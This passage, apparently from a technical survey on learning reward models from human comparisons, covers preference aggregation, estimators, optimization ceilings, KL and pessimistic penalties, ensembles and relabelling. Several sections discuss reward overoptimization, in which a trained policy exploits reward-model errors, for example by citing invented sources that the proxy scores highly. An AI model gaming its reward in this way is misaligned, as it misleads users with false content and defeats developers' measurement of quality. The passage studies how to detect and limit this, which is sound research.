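even with unlimited data. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so for some population any method achieves at most about 40 percent of the best average utility.

For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice this limit. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially in β. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in pairwise comparisons. Gölz and colleagues find that its distortion matches the limit for large β, with or without the constraint. This makes it safer in the worst case, but it would still choose A in the example, because A wins 53.6 percent of comparisons.

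Other data can supply some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time annotators take to decide. In its model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two responses until the evidence reaches a boundary. This tends to happen sooner when the responses differ more in utility, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The method assumes everyone has the same boundary, which amounts to assuming equal noise, so it can't distinguish a person who cares more from one who is more decisive.

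### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues recover the ranking by average utility from ordinary comparisons by adding an assumption about how tastes vary. They first work out what the usual method does when utility is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled weights are then proportional to an average of individual weights in which each person counts according to

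average of p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the person chooses the first response of a pair. This is the variance of her choices. Someone who is close to tossing a coin counts most, and someone who is nearly certain counts for almost nothing. In one of their examples, 70 percent of users gain one unit from a response and 30 percent lose M units. The pooled model favors that response however large M is.

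The problem can arise even when tastes are balanced. Adapting another of their examples, suppose half of users put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humor, while the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on humor. The average weight on humor is zero, but the users who like humor choose less predictably, so they count more in the pooled model. As a result, the model gives humor nearly a quarter of the weight it gives detail. A policy trained on that score would add jokes that bring no benefit on average.

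Developers usually fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The sign estimator instead fits scores whose order agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. With unlimited data, it ranks one response above another when more than half of people choose it over the other, provided that some set of scores can satisfy all these rankings at once.

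The estimator's guarantee requires individual utilities to be symmetric around their average, so that for every person who likes something more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. One response then wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher. Mixed logit with normally distributed tastes satisfies this condition. If utility is linear in the features, the estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logit.

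The 60/40 population isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator would choose A there, just as the pooled model does.

To test the sign estimator on less regular preferences, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs, fitted a utility function to each twin, and treated the average of these functions as the true one. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the usual method ranked about 12 percent of pairs differently from the true average, and the sign estimator about 8 percent. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63 degrees with the usual method and about 41 degrees with the sign estimator.

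The angles suggest a larger difference between the two methods under optimization than the pair rankings do. If a policy could change the features of its responses freely, moving a fixed distance along the estimated weights would achieve 45 percent of the best possible gain with the usual method and 75 percent with the sign estimator. These percentages are the cosines of the angles. Real policies can't change features freely, and the experiment compared scores without training a policy on them. The twins' preferences also came from a language model, so the true rate of disagreement among people may differ. Still, the pooled score ranked most pairs correctly, which the worst-case bounds alone would not suggest.

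### Asking for the best of three

A developer who wants to offer several responses or tailor them to the user needs to know which tastes go together, as well as the averages. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a probit model, in which the utilities of the responses follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations, no matter how many the developer collects.

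An example from Xu and colleagues shows why. A language model guesses a person's favorite pet, choosing from "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people like dogs and half like cats, so each answer wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. Three equally popular, unrelated pets would produce the same pairwise results. But if people choose among all three answers at once, "dog" gets half of the choices, whereas each of three unrelated pets would get a third.

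Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best of three responses identify both the average utilities and their correlations, up to the usual normalization. For n responses, the number of choices they need grows roughly as n², and they show no method can do substantially better. In one simulation with equal average utilities and strong correlations, they predicted a person's choice between two items from her ranking of four others. The model fitted to three-way choices was right 79 percent of the time, while plain logit and a probit fitted to pairs were each right about half the time.

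On real ratings of films and jokes and rankings of sushi, the three-way model was rarely more than two percentage points more accurate than logit, because most of the predictable variation was in average popularity. Correlations in people's tastes mattered more for choosing a menu. Every model chose fatty tuna for a one-item menu. For two items, logit added ordinary tuna, which largely pleases the same people, whereas the three-way model chose ordinary tuna and sea urchin. More people found their favorite sushi on the three-way model's menu, although the researchers caution that this doesn't measure welfare directly.

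Three-way choices can do harm if the developer keeps plain logit, which assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, which Train suspected in the BART forecast, the odds between two options stay fixed whatever else is offered. Xu and colleagues imagine that 60 percent of people prefer concise explanations, 40 percent prefer verbose ones, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. When annotators compare one message of each kind, the concise one wins 60 percent of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

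If a second concise message is added, the people who like concise messages split between the two, so each gets 30 percent of the choices and the verbose message gets 40 percent. A logit fitted to these choices scores the verbose message higher than either concise one by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, so a policy that maximizes the score writes verbose messages even though nobody's taste has changed. The model treats the two nearly identical messages as separate alternatives, as it would treat a duplicate bus line.

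The problem gets worse when the reference policy already writes what most people want, because annotators then see many similar good messages. Xu and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, if the policy writes concise messages 80 percent of the time and annotators choose among four messages, training favors verbose messages unless at least 66 percent of people prefer concise ones.

They suggest converting such choices into pairs but warn that this may have its own flaws. In the three-message example, the error remains if a developer records only that the chosen message beat each of the others. Each choice of a concise message then counts as one win over the verbose message, while each choice of the verbose message counts as two wins over concise ones. As a result, the verbose message wins 57 percent of its comparisons with concise messages. Complete rankings would avoid the error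 here, because everyone who prefers concise messages would rank both above the verbose one.

Some methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which is meant to train a policy to write each kind of message as often as people prefer it. In their example, people prefer concise messages 60 percent of the time, so the policy should write them that often. But the method matches the odds between individual messages, so with 10 possible concise messages and 100 verbose ones, the policy writes a concise message only 13 percent of the time. Since there are many more ways to say something at length than briefly, they expect the method to favor long responses.

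### What richer taste models repair

Mixed logit and latent class models address the cause of these errors by allowing preferences to differ between people. In the 60/40 example, a latent class model with the right two groups would estimate gaps of +2 and −4, predict the same 53.6 percent, and give the correct average of −0.4. It would also account for two concise messages competing mainly for the same people.

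The developer first has to find the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. This seems too strong as a general claim, because Gölz and colleagues point out that enough repeated comparisons by one person would reveal her utilities up to a constant. Even two comparisons per person help. If people chose twice between responses like A and B, with independent noise, 47 percent of the divided population would choose A both times, compared with 29 percent of a population in which everyone slightly preferred A. Economists routinely collect several choices from each respondent for this reason. A developer who does the same needs to record which annotator made which choice.

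Strong preferences remain hard to measure. If the minority disliked A by 6 units instead of 4, the average preference for A would fall from −0.4 to −1.2, but A's share would only fall from 53.6 to 52.9 percent. If each person made five comparisons, 99 percent of the minority would choose B every time, up from 91 percent. The welfare ranking can therefore depend on differences that even a flexible model can estimate only roughly, or whose estimates come from the assumed distribution of tastes.

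Adding groups also leaves less data for each one. In the experiment with digital twins, a model with two latent classes did better than the pooled model, but models with three and five classes did worse than the two-class model. The sign estimator did better than all of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that learning separately for every combination of K overlapping groups can require solving up to 2^K problems, or 1,024 for ten groups.

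Finally, even a model that describes the groups perfectly doesn't determine what the policy should write. Maximizing average utility and minimizing the largest loss to either group both select B, while majority rule selects A. Rawat notes that some methods make the choice of rule explicit, such as MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off group. If the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, the policy can write A for the majority and B for the minority, which makes average utility 1.2 units higher than writing B for everyone.

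## How far a learned reward can be optimized

A developer who has settled what the policy should maximize still has only a limited number of comparisons to learn it from. A small average error on annotated responses guarantees little once the policy is optimized for high scores, but there is a clearer answer to the more modest question of the largest improvement that a given number of comparisons can support. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), who also devised the sign estimator, propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

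### A ceiling set by distance and data

The model starts with a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant, and the policy must choose one of them. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards or future prompts. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ.

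Let K be the KL divergence that the developer allows, and let the gain be the optimized policy's average reward minus μ. Then, however the developer uses the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first half of the proof uses distance from the reference policy to bound the gain in true reward. Under that policy, the chosen response's true reward is normal with standard deviation σ, so the inequality that limited how far training can raise the average score also caps the gain in average true reward at σ√(2K). Even a developer who knew every reward exactly would have to move further from the reference policy to gain more.

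The second half concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can gain only by choosing a response that annotators saw, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. Let Z be the highest reward among them minus μ, or zero if none is above average. The gain can't exceed E[Z], and for any t > 0

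exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of several exponentials with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

With the best choice of t, the right-hand side becomes σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). This half does not depend on how noisy the annotators are or what kind of reward model the developer fits.

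The table shows the ceiling set by the data when p = 0.01, the KL divergence at which the two ceilings are equal, and the number of responses best-of-n would have to draw to reach that divergence.

| Comparisons, M | Data ceiling | KL divergence (nats) | Responses drawn, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.9σ | 4.1 | 160 |
| 30,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 | 16,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 | 160,000 |

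Ten times as much data justifies drawing about ten times as many responses, but increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only half a standard deviation. Doubling the ceiling from 4.2 standard deviations would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling has the right form by constructing a case in which annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals the complete ranking of those responses. As the data and the KL budget grow with p fixed, the gain in this case comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, annotators could rank about 775 responses. About eight would be relevant to a given prompt, and the best of these would be about 1.4σ above average, a third of the ceiling. Another choice of pairs might do better, but the formula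 is more useful for predicting how slowly the gain grows than for predicting its size.

In this model, optimizing harder also can't lower the true reward on average, because each response's score is its expected reward given the data. Past the ceiling, more optimization just stops helping. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured could occur here only if the reward model made worse use of its data.

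### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on real reward models, again with a model in place of people. The gold reward came from an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real users and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, increasing the number by adding prompts. They then used each proxy to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

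For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than the other three did. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) and ln M could not be distinguished, and ln M fitted slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it grows as √(ln M). The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

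The fit doesn't show that the model's explanation is right. The test prompts and responses were new, so if rewards really were independent, the comparisons would have contained no information about those responses, and the proxies would have gained nothing. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts, and a developer has no direct way to measure it. Their advice to let the KL budget grow like ln(pM) can therefore help her adjust a working budget when she collects more data, but not set the first one. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

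### Independent rewards and shared attributes

In a correct logit with a few attributes, by contrast, every comparison helps estimate the value of every alternative. Suppose products differ in 20 yes-or-no attributes, which gives about a million possible products, and each attribute is worth half a unit of utility. A thousand comparisons of random pairs involve at most 2,000 of these products. Yet each estimated weight would typically be nearly five standard errors from zero, so the analyst would almost certainly identify the best of the million products, even if it wasn't in the survey. If the million values were independent, the chance that the best product had appeared in the survey would be at most 0.2 percent.

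Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that reward is a weighted sum of d known features, which allows for both extremes. If the features are a short list of attributes, the model is the economist's logit. If every response has its own feature, d equals the number of responses, and each response needs its own comparisons. In directions the data cover, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/M).

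Real reward models lie somewhere between independent rewards and rewards based on a correct, short list of attributes. The proxies of Aouad and colleagues chose better responses to prompts they had never been trained on, so the comparisons carried over. But with a correct, short list of attributes, the gain would level off near its maximum, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly like 1/√M or faster. The researchers did not fit such a curve, but if the ten results for the smallest proxy had lain exactly on the √(ln M) line, a curve with a 1/√M shortfall would have explained only about 89 percent of their variation. The pattern of growth was therefore closer to that of independent rewards, even though the proxies clearly relied on shared features. One possible reason is that training keeps changing the features, so a larger dataset determines more of them.

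### What a KL limit leaves open

A predicted choice can be trusted only if the alternatives lie within the range of the data. Limiting KL divergence is meant to restore this condition by keeping the policy's responses similar to those the annotators saw.

KL divergence only loosely limits how much more probable a response can become, because it rises with the logarithm of that increase. Suppose a policy starts writing a certain response 10 percent of the time. If the reference policy wrote it once in 1,000 tries, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If the reference policy wrote it once in a million tries, the divergence is still only 1.06 nats, although annotators would almost never have seen that response. The average probability ratio C, which limits how much a reward model's average error can grow, is 11 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

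A KL penalty is easy to compute and needs no estimate of where the reward model is wrong. Without that estimate, it penalizes a harmless change of wording as much as a move toward invented sources if both are equally improbable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping early. Their training algorithm also discourages each update from moving far from the previous policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the reference policy, though they do not know why.

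### Choosing by the lower end of the estimate

A developer can instead penalize uncertainty directly, which researchers call pessimism. If she replaces each score with a lower bound on the true reward, she can't overvalue any policy.

Zhu and colleagues show how to compute such a limit when reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let θ̂ be the estimated weights, φ̄ the average features of a policy's responses and v the features of a typical response in the data. The policy's lower limit is

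(φ̄ − v)′θ̂ − f · √[(φ̄ − v)′ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)]

where Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction. The square root is large when the policy differs from typical responses in ways that the compared responses barely did, just as the standard error was large for the fast, cheap bus. The factor f shrinks as data accumulate. The developer then picks the policy with the highest lower limit. Robust product design, which also plans for the worst plausible model, follows the same logic.

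Zhu and colleagues choose f so that, with high probability, the limits hold for all policies at once. A limit therefore remains valid when the search uses it to select a policy, unlike an ordinary confidence interval. How much worse the selected policy is than a good policy then depends on how well the data cover the good policy's average features. The data don't have to cover bad policies, because the penalty keeps the search away from whatever the data don't cover.

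Suppose annotators compare responses A and B thousands of times, but compare C with A only once, and C wins by luck. Maximum likelihood then gives C the highest score allowed, and further comparisons of A with B don't correct the mistake. The lower limit for C stays low because its penalty is large. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four responses, the policy chosen by maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√M.

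Pessimism also gives low scores to responses that are new and truly better. Its guarantee assumes that the features include everything that matters, so the penalty can't distinguish real sources from invented ones if no feature does. In a large network whose features change during training, the developer can't compute the limit exactly and has to approximate it.

### A pessimistic version of best-of-n

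Huang and colleagues apply pessimism without estimating uncertainty feature by feature. They penalize the average ratio C instead of KL divergence, and the best policy under that penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/τ}

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 4 and τ is 0.1, no response can become more than 41 times as probable, compared with e⁴⁰ times under the KL formula.

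The earlier example shows the difference. In it, one response in 1,000 cites an invented source and gets the highest score, 1.16. The table compares three methods, each tuned so that the ordinary responses it returns have an average score of 0.93.

| Method | Responses with a false citation | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-14 | 1.4% | 0.89 |
| Penalty on the average ratio | 1.8% | 0.88 |
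| KL penalty | 14% | 0.52 |

Best-of-n does well here because n limits how much more probable any response can become. Its weakness is that n also determines how many good responses there are to choose from. Huang and colleagues' algorithm separates these two effects. It draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability that rises with its score above λ, so it doesn't always return the top one. With τ fixed, the guarantee no longer worsens as n grows.

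With the right τ, the pessimistic method's regret is at most a constant times ε√C_g, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error and C_g is the average ratio for a good policy. Apart from the constant, this matches the earlier lower limit for every method. In the worst case, best-of-n has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), even with the best n. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then gives best-of-n a regret of about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the pessimistic method when coverage is good. But the right τ depends on ε and C_g, and the developer knows neither.

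The experiments support the pessimistic method mainly when the reward model is weak. The researchers used school mathematics problems, with 8,192 responses per problem from a small open model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic version raised it by 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic version by 12.4 percent. The comparison also gives the pessimistic version an advantage, because the researchers report its results at the best τ but did not tune n. They suspect the results are so close because each answer was simply right or wrong, and according to their theory, best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

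### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-n sampling, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the last two methods showed no overoptimization, while the plain average still did when 25 percent of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the last two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

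A little algebra shows what an ensemble can't do. Write the error of member k as b + uₖ, where b is the same for every member and the uₖ are independent. With m members, the variance of the average score's error is

Var(b) + Var(u)/m

If b and each uₖ have a standard deviation of 0.5, one model's error has a standard deviation of 0.71 and the average of five has 0.55. Adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5. Disagreement between members depends only on the uₖ, so it cannot reveal b. If every member scores false citations at 1.16, the lowest score is also 1.16, which is as wrong as any single member's score. An economist's standard error similarly omits the error in the assumed shape of utility.

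Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they generalized better when their members came from separately pretrained networks than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited several flaws that all the members shared. The most useful ensemble also takes the most compute, because it requires pretraining several networks. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because the members share most of one network. According to its survey, members with small trainable additions inside the network resist exploitation better than members that differ only in their last layer. That fits the algebra, because members that share more of a network probably share more errors.

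### Fresh comparisons

None of these methods gives the developer new information about what people prefer. She can get some by asking annotators to compare responses from the current policy, and then refit the reward model with those comparisons included. The data then cover the kinds of responses the policy now produces, and they can reveal an attribute that the reward model had missed.

Such comparisons are especially informative because optimization has already selected for the reward model's mistakes. In the false-citation example, best-of-100 returns an invented source 9.5 percent of the time, so about 180 of 1,000 pairs of its responses would include one, compared with about two of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy. The developer can also choose which pairs to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly, which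 is how a survey designer would separate the effects of fare and travel time.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

so k rounds add βd ln k. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 0.90. Three rounds covering the same total distance would give 1.88.

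This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances, measured as the square root of KL divergence, add up. The first assumption is doubtful, because improvements should get harder to find as the policy gets better. Keeping β constant presumably also requires a full set of new comparisons in each round. If both assumptions held for any number of rounds, the developer could raise the gold reward without limit by adding rounds. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. Adding rounds also doesn't help with the ordinary optimizer's curse, which they associate with α.

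*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated relabelling with a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased with each round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization. When the policy restarts, the distances from each round don't accumulate, so the simulation doesn't directly test the formula. Still, it suggests that a developer shouldn't count on large gains from a tenth round.

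### Updating the reward model without new labels

Because annotation is slow, some researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date without it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a response. The paper's method, R2M, adds a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text and gives the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the module and the reward model's last layer on these pairs. A second term in the objective widens the gaps between scores.

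With an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M achieved a win rate of 38.2 percent on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 30.2 percent for the same training algorithm with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating only the last layer, without them, gave a win rate of 31.8 percent, and replacing them with random noise gave 26.4 percent.

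These are sizable gains, but R2M doesn't restore the condition that fresh comparisons restore. The reward model is trained on labels it produces itself, so if it overvalues invented sources, it will label a response that contains one as preferred, and training on that label will reinforce the mistake. Huang, Xia and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the error is lower with R2M, but the error itself may not be. It is encouraging that their policies moved further from the reference policy and still won more comparisons, though final win rates don't show how much further the policies could move before quality fell.

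### Relabelling and test markets

Firms that use a taste model to choose a new product's design have a similar problem, so they may sell the product in a few cities before launching it nationally. In a test market, as in relabelling, people respond to the alternative that the search selected, so the estimation errors that made it look attractive don't bias the result.

Buyers in a test market spend their own money and live with the product, so their choices are better evidence of willingness to pay than annotators' choices, and their repeat purchases can reveal defects that nobody noticed in the shop. An annotator who prefers a confident answer may never learn that it was wrong. But a test market is slow and covers one or two designs, while annotators can judge thousands of different responses in the same time.

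The bigger difference is that the company usually launches the product it tested, whereas the developer refits the reward model and optimizes again. Her final policy is therefore not the one that annotators judged, and it may exploit errors in the refitted model. In this respect, relabelling is more like the pilot study that a survey designer uses to correct the range of prices before the main survey.

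To get the kind of evidence a test market provides, the developer has to stop optimizing and have people compare the finished policy with the old one. If the new policy wins 55 percent of 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95 percent interval for its true win rate runs from about 52 to 58 percent, however she found the policy. The interval may not hold if she tests many candidates and picks the winner. If she tests 20 policies this way, all as good as the old one, and releases the one that wins most often, its measured win rate will be about 3 points too high on average, and she will need new comparisons to estimate its true win rate.
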